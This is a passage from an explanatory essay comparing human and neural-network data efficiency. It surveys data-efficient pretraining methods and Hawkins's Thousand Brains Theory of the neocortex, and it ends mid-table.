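All the networks in these video experiments learned passively. A child can open a box to see what is inside, but a network trained on the recording can't choose what the video shows. A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein suggests that this kind of control matters for learning. One kitten walked around a striped chamber while its movements carried a second kitten in a small basket, so both saw much the same thing. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its paws by sight. Animals can therefore fail to learn from data that would be sufficient if they controlled it. A network trained on a child's video benefits somewhat from the child's choices about where to look, but the child made those choices based on their own interests, not on what the network still had to learn.

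Repetition, however, gives the networks an advantage. Choshen and colleagues allow ten passes over the text because people can remember an experience and learn from it again, but consider hundreds of passes implausible. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified treating a second pass as a memory. A child who recalls yesterday's conversation probably remembers its meaning and a few phrases, while the network gets every word again. Wilcox (2025) and the other BabyLM organisers accept part of this criticism, saying that networks can learn robust grammar from a human-scale amount of text, but not yet by a process that plausibly resembles human learning.

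The networks in these experiments are also much smaller than the brain. Most BabyLM networks have between 24 and 125 million parameters, because larger ones trained in the usual way tend to memorise a small dataset instead of learning general patterns. The brain has roughly a million times as many synapses as these networks have parameters. The failures therefore don't rule out Gwern Branwen's proposal about oversized networks, which nobody has tested at close to the brain's scale.

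With about as much data as a child or chick gets, generic networks can learn to recognise objects from new angles, form useful visual categories, connect some common nouns with what they refer to and prefer most grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They don't reliably learn to form complex questions, keep track of moving objects, judge everyday physical actions, follow the norms of conversation or learn a new task from a few examples. Much larger models do most of these things after training on trillions of words, so the abilities don't require an undiscovered algorithm. How children acquire them from so little language remains unexplained, and the claim that neural networks are missing an ingredient is most plausible for these abilities.

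## Attempts to train AI on less data

Developers have had little reason to train language models on small amounts of text, because fresh text was plentiful and computation was the main expense. That is changing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. Researchers have therefore begun to study how much a network can learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. The results of this work roughly indicate how much of the human advantage existing methods could explain.

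### Using the same text again

The simplest way to train a network on less text is to repeat the text. The network still learns something from a passage the second time, because seeing it once changes the weights only slightly. After many passes, though, the network starts to memorise the wording. Its error on the training text keeps falling while its error on new text rises, which is called overfitting.

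In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much a language model gains from training on the same text repeatedly. According to *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Muennighoff's team found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as an equal amount of fresh text, and that the benefit shrank rapidly after about 40 passes. Four passes therefore reduce the need for text nearly fourfold, but they don't save computation, because the network still processes the same number of tokens.

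In Muennighoff's formula, extra passes over the data never make a model worse, but Kim and colleagues found that they eventually do. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds that larger networks overfit faster on repeated text. This is another problem for the idea that people need little data because their brains are so large.

### Preventing memorisation

Kim and colleagues looked for ways to avoid overfitting on 200 million tokens of web text, which is not far from the 200 million words that Patel thinks a person receives by adulthood. The first was weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. If λ is the strength of the pull, the rule for changing a weight becomes:

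new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w + λ × w)

A weight now stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up. That makes it harder for the network to store the wording of a single passage, so it relies more on recurring patterns. Developers usually set λ to about 0.1, but the largest networks in the study needed 30 times that. With the usual setting, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The stronger setting reversed this, and the larger network learned as much as a network trained in the best conventional way would have learned from 2.1 times as much text.

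The researchers then trained several networks, called an ensemble, on the same text from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. Each network picks up slightly different patterns, so some of their mistakes cancel out. An ensemble of five large networks matched conventional training on 3.75 times as much text. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 5.17, but that is an estimate for infinitely many networks of infinite size.

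An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use, because every network in it has to process each question. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this computation by having an ensemble of eight small networks generate text, then training one small network on that text and the original data. The single network kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's benefit.

Another way to discourage memorisation is to hide some of the words during training, so that the network can't depend on any exact sequence. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tried this on a network that already had strong weight decay. They estimated that it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

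### The NanoGPT Slowrun

The largest published reduction in pretraining data so far comes from the NanoGPT Slowrun, a challenge set by a research group called Q Labs. Entrants train a language model on 100 million tokens and can use as much computation as they like. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble totaling 18 billion parameters had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold reduction. By June, *q0*, by Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), had increased the reduction to 12.9-fold.

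Their method produces a large ensemble without training every network from the beginning:

1. Train a network with 1.8 billion parameters for two passes over the text, starting with a high learning rate and gradually lowering it. Save a copy once the network has settled.
2. Raise the learning rate again, which pushes the network towards a different solution, and repeat the process many times.
3. After the first few rounds, train the network to match the previous copy's predictions as well as the text. These predictions contain extra information. The text may have only "dog", for example, while the copy also gives "cat" a high probability.
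4. Use a separate sample of text to decide how much each copy should count in the final average.

The main experiment ran this process from two random starting points and saved 64 copies from each, making a total of 256 passes over the text. This reduced the data needed 12-fold. The 12.9-fold reduction took 960 passes, or 96 billion tokens of processing, to match what the standard model would learn from about 1.3 billion tokens. That is 74 times as much processing if the standard model reads each token once.

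These savings are measured by how well the models predict text. Mandal and colleagues also tested the models on three multiple-choice tests of basic science and everyday physical knowledge. The best version averaged 66.0 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for an ordinary ensemble.

The Slowrun's 100 million tokens are close to the upper limit in BabyLM, so its results apply fairly directly to the amount of language a child hears. Even with a 13-fold saving, training on that text would be equivalent to training on about 1.3 billion tokens, and networks seem to need at least 2.5 billion for in-context learning. The best Slowrun method might therefore not produce in-context learning from as much language as a child hears, though nobody seems to have tested this.

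### Writing new text from old

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so a network might be trained on a scientific paper and on a program based on it, but never on the connection between them. To use such connections, Yang and colleagues searched a collection of web pages for pairs of similar documents and trained a network to generate the second document in each pair from the first. They then used this network to generate billions of tokens of new documents, which they mixed with the real ones to pretrain a model from scratch.

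The generated documents are more than paraphrases of real ones. For example, given a real post about coffeehouses in San Diego, the network wrote one document about espresso machines and another comparing the city's coffee with New York's.

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained three models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. One model went through the same 10 billion tokens 20 times and scored 47.7 per cent on average across six question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion generated tokens raised the score by 2.3 points. A model trained on 200 billion different real tokens scored 5.5 points higher than the first. The generated text gave 42 per cent of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text.

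The figure was 48 per cent in a larger experiment that started from 50 billion tokens, although its comparison model had less than ten times as much real text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis that also describes the method, reports 58 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters.

These percentages are shares of an improvement in test scores, so they don't directly measure how much text the method saves. Yang and colleagues note that scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. On that assumption, getting 42 per cent of the benefit of a twentyfold increase would take 20^0.42, or about 3.5, times as much text.

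The three models processed the same number of tokens in training, but that count leaves out the computation used to find the pairs, train the network that writes and generate the text. Knoche also points out that the search for similar documents used an outside network trained on other data. About 15 per cent of the generated documents in the main experiment contained factual errors, compared with 2 per cent of the real ones. In the larger experiment, the figure for generated documents fell to 9 per cent.

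### Patterns without words

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, gave language models useful practice on cellular automata before training them on language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, with a fixed rule setting each cell's next state based on its neighbours. The researchers used 12 × 12 grids with ten possible states for each cell. They made a new rule for every sequence of grids by giving a tiny neural network random weights, and they discarded sequences that were too regular. The language model had to predict how each grid would change. Because the rule was different for each sequence, the model could succeed only by working it out from the earlier grids.

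After 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models went through ordinary pretraining on web pages, mathematics or computer code. Models without the extra stage needed 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same error as these models used in both stages combined. The patterns also helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier in the text. This suggests that the models had learned a general way of using earlier text to work out a rule.

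The result shows that a short program can produce a useful prior without any information about the world. A genome has room for short programs, so evolution could have found something similar. Before a young mammal's eyes open, for instance, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retinas and help organise its visual system. But the benefit for language models is small. On a test of school mathematics, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. Lee and colleagues haven't tested the method on the trillions of tokens that leading models use.

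### Learning Minecraft from recordings

In the video game Minecraft, getting a diamond takes a long series of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe and digging deep underground. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap built an agent called Dreamer 4 that learned to do this in 2025 without playing the real game during training. Knoche describes how it worked. The researchers had about 2,500 hours of video of people playing, with a record of their mouse movements and key presses. Training went roughly like this:

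1. A large network learns to predict what will appear on the screen after each action. This network is the world model.
2. The agent learns from the recordings how people act when they pursue a particular goal, and notes in the recordings show when they achieved it.
3. The agent practises inside the world model, which produces an imagined version of the game. Actions that lead to imagined success become more likely.
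4. The researchers put the finished agent into the real game.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. It did much better than earlier agents that imitated players, even though they had 100 times as much data. Its world model also needed few recorded actions. Given all 2,500 hours of video but mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of those hours, it still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. A learner might therefore get most of its knowledge of the world by watching, and need much less experience of acting.

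This hundredfold saving is larger than any in language, but it doesn't make Dreamer 4 as efficient as a person. Someone who watched five hours of Minecraft a day would need well over a year to get through the recordings, and most new players learn the game much sooner. The recordings also came from people who already knew how to play. Being the first agent to get a diamond doesn't mean it gets one reliably. As with EfficientZero V2, the saving shrinks or disappears if imagined practice counts as experience, as Byrnes thinks it should in comparisons with people.

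Knoche expects language models to benefit from a similar approach. Developers already train them by trial and error on mathematics and programming, but the models don't practise inside a learned world model. One reason, which a reader raised in reply to his essay, is that running a program is often more accurate and takes less computation than having a network predict its output. A world model would be more useful where real attempts are slow or expensive, as in robotics. Nobody has yet built one general enough for everything language models do.

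### Changing the learning rule

All these methods still use backpropagation and gradient descent. Weight decay slightly changes the learning rule, and the other methods mostly change what the network learns from. If brains learn quickly because they have a better learning rule, as proponents of the missing-ingredient claim often assume, replacing gradient descent might save much more data.

Researchers have tried many variations of gradient descent. Most leading models use Adam, a version from 2014 that sets a separate step size for each weight based on how that weight's recent corrections have varied. Knoche notes that researchers spent years proposing replacements that beat Adam on some narrow test, yet Adam is still widely used. A newer method called Muon does bring real improvements, but they are far smaller than the gap between AI and human data efficiency. This record is only limited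 evidence that a better learning rule couldn't close the gap, because most of these researchers were trying to reduce computation when data was plentiful, rather than to learn the most from each example.

Brains almost certainly don't use standard backpropagation. Backpropagation sends error signals backwards through the same connection strengths that carried signals forwards, and it needs separate phases for the two directions and coordinated changes across all the layers. Neuroscientists haven't found an obvious equivalent of any of these in the brain. They have proposed learning rules that depend mainly on information available at each connection. Some require running a network many times before each change to its connection strengths, and others require additional helper networks. None matches backpropagation with Adam on the tasks that leading AI models perform.

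Knoche concludes that the brain's learning rule is probably not much better than gradient descent. He argues that biological rules are adapted to slow, noisy cells that can't easily communicate over long distances, and computer chips don't have those limits. This is a good reason to doubt that a biological rule would run faster on a chip, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would need less data, since a rule could waste computation and still learn more from each example. But no one has yet published a biological rule that brings the amount of data a large network needs close to what a human needs.

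### Companies looking for a new approach

According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, a company called Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to build AI that learns more as people do. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models, which is roughly the ratio of the text models train on to the words a person takes in. It plans to try new loss functions and may replace gradient descent.

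Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. The Decoder reported that he was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion. He said he left OpenAI because this kind of basic research was no longer a priority there.

Both companies have described goals, which are not evidence that the missing-ingredient claim is true. Core Automation's goal also falls far short of the human example. A hundredfold reduction from 15 trillion tokens would leave 150 billion, about 750 times the 200 million words in Patel's estimate.

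### Whether the savings multiply

If the methods saved data independently, a developer could multiply their savings together. The table shows how much text each method saves relative to its baseline, which is also listed.

| Method | Baseline | Data saved | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four passes | One pass over fresh text | Nearly 4 times | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Strong weight decay | Best conventional training | 2.1 times | Kim and colleagues |
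| Strong weight decay and five networks | Best conventional training | 3.75 times | Kim and colleagues |
| Many linked copies, 960 passes | Standard Slowrun model | 12.9 times | Mandal and colleagues |
| Hidden words | Strong weight decay | 1.3 times | Xu and colleagues |
| Generated documents | Twenty passes | About 3.5 times, by the rough conversion above | Yang and colleagues |
| Cellular automata first | Ordinary pretraining | 1.3 to 1.6 times | Lee and colleagues |

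The 12.9-fold saving already includes repetition, strong weight decay and an ensemble, so only the last four rows can be multiplied. Their product is 12.9 × 1.3 × 3.5 × 1.6, or about 94. That would almost reach Core Automation's goal, but if the gap is 100,000-fold, a factor of about 1,000 would remain. Closing it would take ten more methods that each halve the data needed, with no overlap in their savings.

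Even the 94-fold figure is probably too high, because several of the methods solve the same problem. Xu and colleagues compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn by filling in words hidden at random. With the usual weight decay and 100 million tokens, the ordinary model's error was 3.88 and the diffusion model's was 3.60. Strong weight decay alone reduced the ordinary model's error to 3.42. If the two improvements had added up, a diffusion model with strong weight decay would have reached 3.14, but it reached only 3.48. That figure may be slightly too high, because the method for measuring a diffusion model's error can overstate it. Still, hiding words and weight decay both prevent memorisation, so a network that already uses one gains much less from the other.

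The baselines differ as well, and a weak baseline makes any method look better. Kim and colleagues report a 17.5-fold saving in data for mathematics, where an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a single model trained on 73 billion. Both started from the same pretrained Llama model, but the single model used another research team's default settings. When Kim and colleagues adjusted the settings and repeated the text, the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens rose from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent. Part of the saving therefore comes from comparing a well-adjusted system with a poorly adjusted one.

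Some methods seem to work together. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, generated documents and a larger network helped on different tests, and Kim and colleagues gained more from ensembles of large networks than from ensembles of small ones. Kim and colleagues also predict from fitted curves that their data savings would stay about the same with more training data, although their largest experiment used only 1.6 billion tokens.

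The increases in computation can multiply too. An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation to train as one network, and making 30 passes over the data instead of one multiplies that by another 30. Knoche expects most future savings in data to require more computation. Lee and colleagues' cellular automata are an exception because they reduced both data and computation, but they produced one of the smallest savings in the table.

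## What the Thousand Brains Theory claims

Most attempts to reduce the training data a machine needs keep the standard neural network. Jeff Hawkins wants to replace it with an architecture modelled on the neocortex. He and his colleagues think this architecture would let a machine learn an object from a few touches or glances, as people can.

### One circuit for every job

The human neocortex is a folded sheet about 2.5 millimetres thick. Anatomists divide it into six layers, numbered from the outside in. Most signals from the senses pass through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and enter the cortex at layer 4. Layers 2 and 3 send their output to other parts of the cortex, and layer 5 also sends signals to the centres that control movement.

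In the 1950s, the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single neurons in the touch area of cats and monkeys. When his electrode went straight down through the layers of the cortex, the neurons it met responded to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. Neurons a short distance to the side could respond to something different. Mountcastle concluded that the cortex is made of small vertical units, now called cortical columns. They are roughly half a millimetre across, and each contains tens of thousands of neurons, according to *Columnar connectome*. *The life of the cortical column* reports that many columns have no clear edges and that in the visual cortex they can form curving slabs.

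In 1978, Mountcastle proposed that all columns do basically the same job. If he was right, the visual cortex handles sight because the eyes connect to it, not because it has a special circuit. Douglas and Martin reported in *Neuronal Circuits of the Neocortex* (2004) that the cortex has the same basic organisation wherever researchers have looked. But circuits that look alike can still work differently, and Mountcastle wrote in *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997) that columns in different large areas may vary in their cells, connections and way of processing. He also admitted that nobody could say precisely what any small area of cortex does, which Hawkins attempts to explain with his theory.

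### From a hierarchy to thousands of models

Hawkins presented his first theory in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee. He argued that the cortex is a memory system that constantly predicts what will happen next. Like most neuroscientists, he thought the cortex worked as a hierarchy, in which lower regions detect simple patterns and higher regions combine them into objects. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) turned this theory into a mathematical model in which the levels exchange probabilities to find the best explanation of the sensory input.

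Hawkins's team then modelled how a layer of neurons could learn sequences, such as the notes of a melody. Learning objects was a different problem, because a melody changes by itself, while what a finger feels on a mug changes only when the finger moves. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017), in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure*, concluded that a column needs a signal for the finger's location on the mug to predict what the finger will feel next. With that signal, a single column could learn a whole object, even in the first regions that sensory signals reach. This was the biggest break with the earlier theory. The researchers didn't know where the location signal came from.

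In *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) suggested that the cortex's location signal comes from cells like grid cells, which track an animal's position in a room. They named the theory for their view that the brain has hundreds or thousands of separate models of each object. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins presented the theory to general readers and argued that intelligent machines will need the same design.

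The latest version of the theory, *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025), gives the thalamus a larger role and describes the cortex as a "heterarchy", meaning that regions work in parallel as well as in a hierarchy. The hierarchy now links objects to their parts, such as a mug to its logo, instead of assembling objects from simple features.

### A finger exploring a mug

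Imagine reaching into a dark box with one finger and finding a mug. According to the theory, the column that receives signals from the fingertip learns the mug like this:

1. The fingertip touches the rim. Cells in layer 4 respond to a thin, rounded edge. The column receives nothing from the rest of the mug.
2. Cells in layer 6 represent where the fingertip is on the mug. When the finger moves, the column gets a copy of the movement command and updates the location.
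3. The cells for the feature and the location are active together, so the connections between them grow stronger. The column has now stored a thin edge at the top of the wall.
4. Another set of cells, in layer 3, stays active while the finger explores. These cells form connections with each pair of feature and location, and together they represent the mug.
5. Before the next movement, the column works out where the finger will land and predicts what it will feel there.

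The theory's central idea is that each column has a reference frame, a coordinate system for storing features at locations relative to an object. In a model of a mug, for example, locations are relative to the mug rather than to the person's body, so the model still works when the mug moves.

Recognising the mug later uses the same parts. The first touch rarely settles what the object is or where the finger is on it. In the model by Lewis, Purdy and colleagues (2019), in *Locations in the Neocortex*, a touch activates every learned location that has the sensed feature. Movement shifts all these candidates, and the next touch eliminates those that don't fit:

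| Touch | What the finger feels | What the object could be |
|---|---|---|
| First | A smooth, curved wall | Mug, drinking glass or tin can |
| Second, a few centimetres higher | A thin, rounded rim | Mug or drinking glass |
| Third, lower and to one side | A loop that sticks out | Mug |

### Keeping track of location

Researchers discovered grid cells in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex of rats, next to the hippocampus. Each cell fires at many places as the animal crosses a room, and these places form a regular triangular pattern. Cells with the same spacing form a module. Because each module's pattern repeats, it takes several modules with different spacings to identify a place.

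A simplified, one-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose one module repeats every 4 centimetres and another every 5. When the finger is 7 centimetres up the side of the mug, the first module reads 3 and the second reads 2, the remainders after dividing 7 by 4 and by 5. If the finger moves up another 2 centimetres, each module adds 2, starting again from zero when it reaches its limit. They now read 1 and 4, and the only height below 20 centimetres that gives those readings is 9.

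The number of places the modules can represent grows quickly with the number of modules. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, ten modules with 20 positions each can represent 20¹⁰ locations, or about 10 trillion. The modules also start from different readings on different objects, so the readings can identify both the mug and the place on it.

Updating a location from movement alone is called path integration. It works for routes the finger has never taken, so the column doesn't have to learn every possible movement across the mug separately.

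The theory doesn't strictly need grid cells. Hawkins and his colleagues think evolution probably reused this complicated mechanism instead of producing another, but they accept that the cortex might track location in some other way.

### Voting between columns

One finger may need many touches to identify a mug, but a whole hand can often do it in a single grasp. The theory explains this with a process Hawkins calls voting. If the input to the thumb's column fits a mug or a glass, and the input to the index finger's column fits a mug or a bowl, only the mug fits both. Long-range connections between the columns strengthen the cells for the mug and help them suppress the cells for the other objects.

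The columns share only the identity of the object, because each finger is at a different location and feels something different. Columns for sight and touch can therefore vote together. In this account, the brain has many partial models of a mug that usually agree, rather than a single central model that combines how it looks with how it feels.

Hawkins and colleagues tested voting in a simulation in 2017. Each object had ten features at fixed locations, and objects shared many features. In one example, a single column took 11 touches to recognise an object, while three connected columns took four. With enough columns, one touch per column was enough. One column with about 6,500 simulated cells could learn 400 objects without mistakes.

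The simulation supplied the location signal, so it didn't test whether a column could work out its own location. Adding columns only slightly increased the number of objects the system could learn. People recognise thousands of objects, and the 2019 paper leaves open how the brain would divide them among its columns.

### Tilted mugs and printed logos

A mug on its side feels different to the same finger, and the hand has to move differently to reach its rim. The column therefore has to allow for the mug's orientation. In *Orientation Invariant Sensorimotor Object Recognition Using Cortical Grid Cells* (2022), Roux and van den Heever, who worked outside Hawkins's team, added orientation cells to each column in a model. The model could then recognise rotated objects from new sequences of movements.

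Hawkins and colleagues now propose that the thalamus makes this correction for signals on their way to the cortex. They suggest that a relay cell in the thalamus has several possible inputs and passes on one at a time, depending on the orientation the column has inferred. Neuroscientists usually think of relay cells as passing on signals from one source. If the proposal is right, a correction learned with one object would work for all objects, including those the person has never seen or touched at that angle.

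The team has also changed its account of how people learn objects made of other objects. In 2019, they proposed "displacement cells" that represent the difference between two locations:

displacement = second location − first location

If a mug has a familiar logo on it, one displacement could link every point on the logo to a point on the mug, so the column would not need to learn the logo again. But a single displacement doesn't work if the logo bends in the middle or grows larger towards one end, and people learn such variations easily.

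The 2025 version therefore stores the relationship point by point. As the finger or eye moves, a column in a lower region represents the logo while a column in a higher region represents the mug. The lower column sends up the identity of the logo, and the higher column sends back the part of the logo that should be there. Two regions are enough for objects with many levels of parts because attention can shift, so that a moment later the higher column can represent the logo and the lower one a letter in it.

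### From objects to language and mathematics

Hawkins uses Mountcastle's proposal to extend the theory to all thought. If every column does the same job, and columns in the touch area use reference frames, then columns that handle language and mathematics must use them too. Hawkins and colleagues call this "highly likely" and add that researchers have detected grid-like activity in people doing abstract tasks.

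For an abstract subject, the column's input could come from other parts of the cortex instead of the senses, and a "movement" could be a mental operation. In mathematics, an equation might be a location, and adding a number to both sides might be a movement to another location. A verb might play a similar role in language. Hawkins's book gives the example of history, where someone can arrange events on a timeline or a map, and each arrangement makes different connections easier to see. The 2017 paper mentions that people find a list easier to memorise when they imagine its items in familiar places.

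These examples show that spatial thinking helps with abstract subjects, but not that all abstract thought is spatial. The theory becomes conjecture here, because the published mechanism deals with physical objects. Muscles and joints clearly signal how a finger has moved, but it is much less clear what would signal to a column how far a thought has moved, or in how many dimensions. Hawkins and colleagues say that a column has to discover the right dimensions for each subject, but they don't explain how.

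Path integration may not suit abstract operations, because their order can matter. A finger that moves 2 centimetres up and 3 to the right across a flat surface reaches the same point in either order. But adding 3 to 5 and then doubling gives 16, while doubling 5 and then adding 3 gives 13. To represent arithmetic this way, a column would need a different rule for updating its location, and the 2019 paper doesn't provide one.

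### How the theory explains fast learning

Hawkins and his colleagues accept the missing-ingredient claim. They think three features of the cortex let people learn without a huge dataset:

1. Structured models. A column starts with a coordinate system, so a few observations are enough to learn the layout of a mug. It can then predict the result of a new movement, or recognise the mug at a new angle, without examples of either. If the mug contains familiar parts, the column only has to learn how they fit together.
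2. Local learning. When two groups of cells are active together, the connections between them strengthen. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning. One exposure can be enough to store a feature at a location, and most other connections stay the same, so old knowledge survives. Gradient descent usually takes many examples and can erase what the network learned before.
3. Movement. A person chooses where to touch or look next and knows how each sensation relates to the last one. A single mug can therefore provide a long series of connected observations.

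*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the usual way of building AI for robots, in which developers first train a model on text and images from the internet and then adapt it to control a body. Children start by exploring objects, and what they learn helps them understand language later.

In this explanation, the speed of learning probably comes mostly from structured models. Any computer can store a sensation after one exposure, so fast storage alone doesn't explain how people recognise a mug they have never seen before. A coordinate system helps because it is a strong prior about solid objects in space. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024), in *The Thousand Brains Project*, also attribute part of the speed to built-in assumptions about the world's spatial structure. A coordinate system might greatly reduce the data needed even without Hebbian learning,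 as built-in knowledge did for the game-playing agent EMPA.

The 2025 paper also raises a problem for the claim about learning from one exposure. In their advice to experimenters, Hawkins and colleagues say that the hippocampus and nearby areas can learn new objects rapidly, while the neocortex learns more slowly. If so, columns may not be what lets someone remember an okapi after seeing one picture. The same paper says that people can learn where a logo sits on a cup in a few glances, because the cortex only has to link two objects it has already learned. That could explain fast learning about familiar objects, but not how the cortex first learned them.

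The theory explains least about language, where the measured gap is largest. It implies that children need to hear fewer words because they already have models of the things those words describe. This is plausible for a word like "mug", but it doesn't explain how children learn grammar, and nobody has used the theory to calculate how many sentences a child should need to hear.

Hawkins's team holds a less strict form of the brain-structure claim. Clay and colleagues are willing to depart from biology wherever another method works better, as long as the main principles remain. They also think deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is better suited to some tasks, such as predicting protein structures.

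### The cortex as a prediction hierarchy

The best-known rival theory is predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied to the visual cortex in 1999. In their model, each level of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below, which sends back only the errors in that prediction. When someone looks at a mug, a high level might predict a handle, a middle level its curves, and a low level the edges of those curves. If the rim has an unexpected chip, the error travels up until some level can account for it.

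Prediction is central to both theories, so evidence that the brain predicts its input doesn't favour either one. They differ more over where the brain represents whole objects. In a standard prediction hierarchy, only regions near the top do this, and the signals sent down concern simpler features. In Hawkins's theory, low regions can also represent a whole object, such as a mug, and the signals sent down include a location on an object.

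Hawkins and his colleagues also say that most theories of the cortex neglect movement. This difference between the Thousand Brains Theory and other theories became smaller in 2024, when Rao published his own sensory-motor theory. Leadholm and colleagues list Rao's theory among the models that combine movement with reference frames.

In *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, Bennett (2020) counts predictive coding and Hawkins's earlier sequence model among the leading accounts of what a column does. He notes that neither had explained how columns coordinate their timing or how attention changes what they process.

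### What the theory predicts

If the theory is right, a machine with these features should learn objects from a few observations and keep learning without forgetting earlier ones. It should recognise objects at new angles, and extra modules should make recognition faster. It should do all this without backpropagation or a deep stack of layers. Some of these predictions have been tested with Monty, the first software built on the theory. But according to the 2025 paper, its ideas about objects made of other objects had not yet been tried in a working model.

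The predictions about brains are more detailed:

- Columns should be able to learn whole objects by themselves, even in the first regions that signals from the eyes or skin reach.
- While a finger explores a familiar mug, some cells in layers 2 and 3 should stay active through every movement. A different object should activate a mostly different set.
- Blocking the long-range connections between columns should slow recognition.
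- Layer 6 should contain cells like grid cells that track locations on objects.
- When someone attends to the logo on a mug, one region should represent the logo while the next region up represents the mug.
- Some cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge only when it is on a particular side of an object. They should keep responding when a familiar object rotates.
- Relay cells in the thalamus should have several inputs strong enough to make them fire, and some mechanism should let only one through at a time.

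The theory depends on some of these predictions more than others. Hawkins and colleagues say that finding grid cells throughout the cortex would be strong evidence for the theory, but that their absence wouldn't disprove its main ideas. The first prediction matters more because voting and the new role for the hierarchy both depend on columns that can represent whole objects.

The theory is also hard to test. The 2019 paper suggests that many cells represent an object together, so a single cell could look like a simple edge detector even if its column had a model of the whole mug. Recordings from one cell at a time can't rule that out. Researchers would need to record from many cells at once, some of them in the deepest layers, while an awake animal explores objects it already knows.

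## Evidence from the cortex for and against the theory

No published experiment appears to have recorded from a whole column while an animal explored a familiar object, so the theory's central claim remains untested. But neuroscientists have evidence on several of its assumptions: that the neocortex works much the same way everywhere, that columns are working units, that the cortex tracks locations, and that sensory areas take part in movement.

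### How uniform the cortex is

Some recordings suggest that activity is organised in the same way across the cortex. *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, published in 2024, reports that fast electrical rhythms are strongest in the upper layers and slow ones in the deep layers, in nearly every area examined in monkeys. Mackey and colleagues disputed this the same year because many of their own recordings didn't show the pattern.

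Gene activity also looks fairly uniform across the adult cortex. According to *Cortical Cartography*, a 2021 review, most studies of adult human tissue found no striking differences between areas, although areas differ more during development. But these studies averaged over all the cells in a sample, which can hide differences between cell types.

The cortex looks less uniform when particular types of cell are counted. *Distribution of calbindin-positive neurons across areas and layers* (2024) counted neurons containing the protein calbindin in marmosets, which are small monkeys. Their density ranged from about 5,000 to 30,000 per cubic millimetre, depending on the area. Areas with a higher density of these neurons also had a higher proportion of them, so the difference wasn't only due to how tightly the cells were packed.

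The layers also vary between areas. *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit* (Beul and Hilgetag, 2015) points out that the standard diagram of cortical wiring comes from the primary visual cortex, which is unusually dense and has unusually distinct layers. Other areas have blurred layers, and the motor cortex has no clear layer 4. The Thousand Brains Theory places a column's sensory features in layer 4, so some areas would have to do the same job with different cells.

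These differences are evidence against the claim that columns are identical, but areas that differ could still share a learning rule. An artificial network can have wide and narrow layers that all learn by gradient descent. In *Confusing cortical columns*, a discussion on the forum of Hawkins's company Numenta, one participant argues that columns' similarities outweigh their differences. The participant also repeats Hawkins's argument from the neocortex's rapid expansion, but says the expansion took tens of thousands of years. Fossil skulls suggest that it took roughly three million, which leaves much more time for areas to specialise.

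Another participant quotes a 2020 paper, *Circuital and Developmental Explanations for the Cortex*, which offers a different explanation of the uniformity. Cortical areas may develop by the same process, in which different inputs gradually turn similar tissue into different circuits. If so, the touch area could use reference frames even if the language areas don't.

### Whether columns are working units

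Mountcastle found that responses to touch change abruptly about every half millimetre, but stained sections of cortex show no borders at those points. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (Haueis and Margulies, 2026) describes how he tried to solve this problem with minicolumns, vertical strings of cells less than a tenth of a millimetre wide. He proposed that connections were stronger within a minicolumn than between neighbouring ones. Later work in the visual cortex of cats found that about 90 per cent of synapses link to neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre from the minicolumn.

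Some areas of the cortex aren't arranged in columns. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, some maps of sound features cover only certain layers, whereas a column should respond similarly in every layer.

The best-known critics, Horton and Adams (2005), reviewed fifty years of research and concluded in *The cortical column* that the column may have no function. One of their main arguments is that animals often function without a columnar structure that related species have. The table gives examples from Haueis and Margulies.

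| Structure | Animals without it | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
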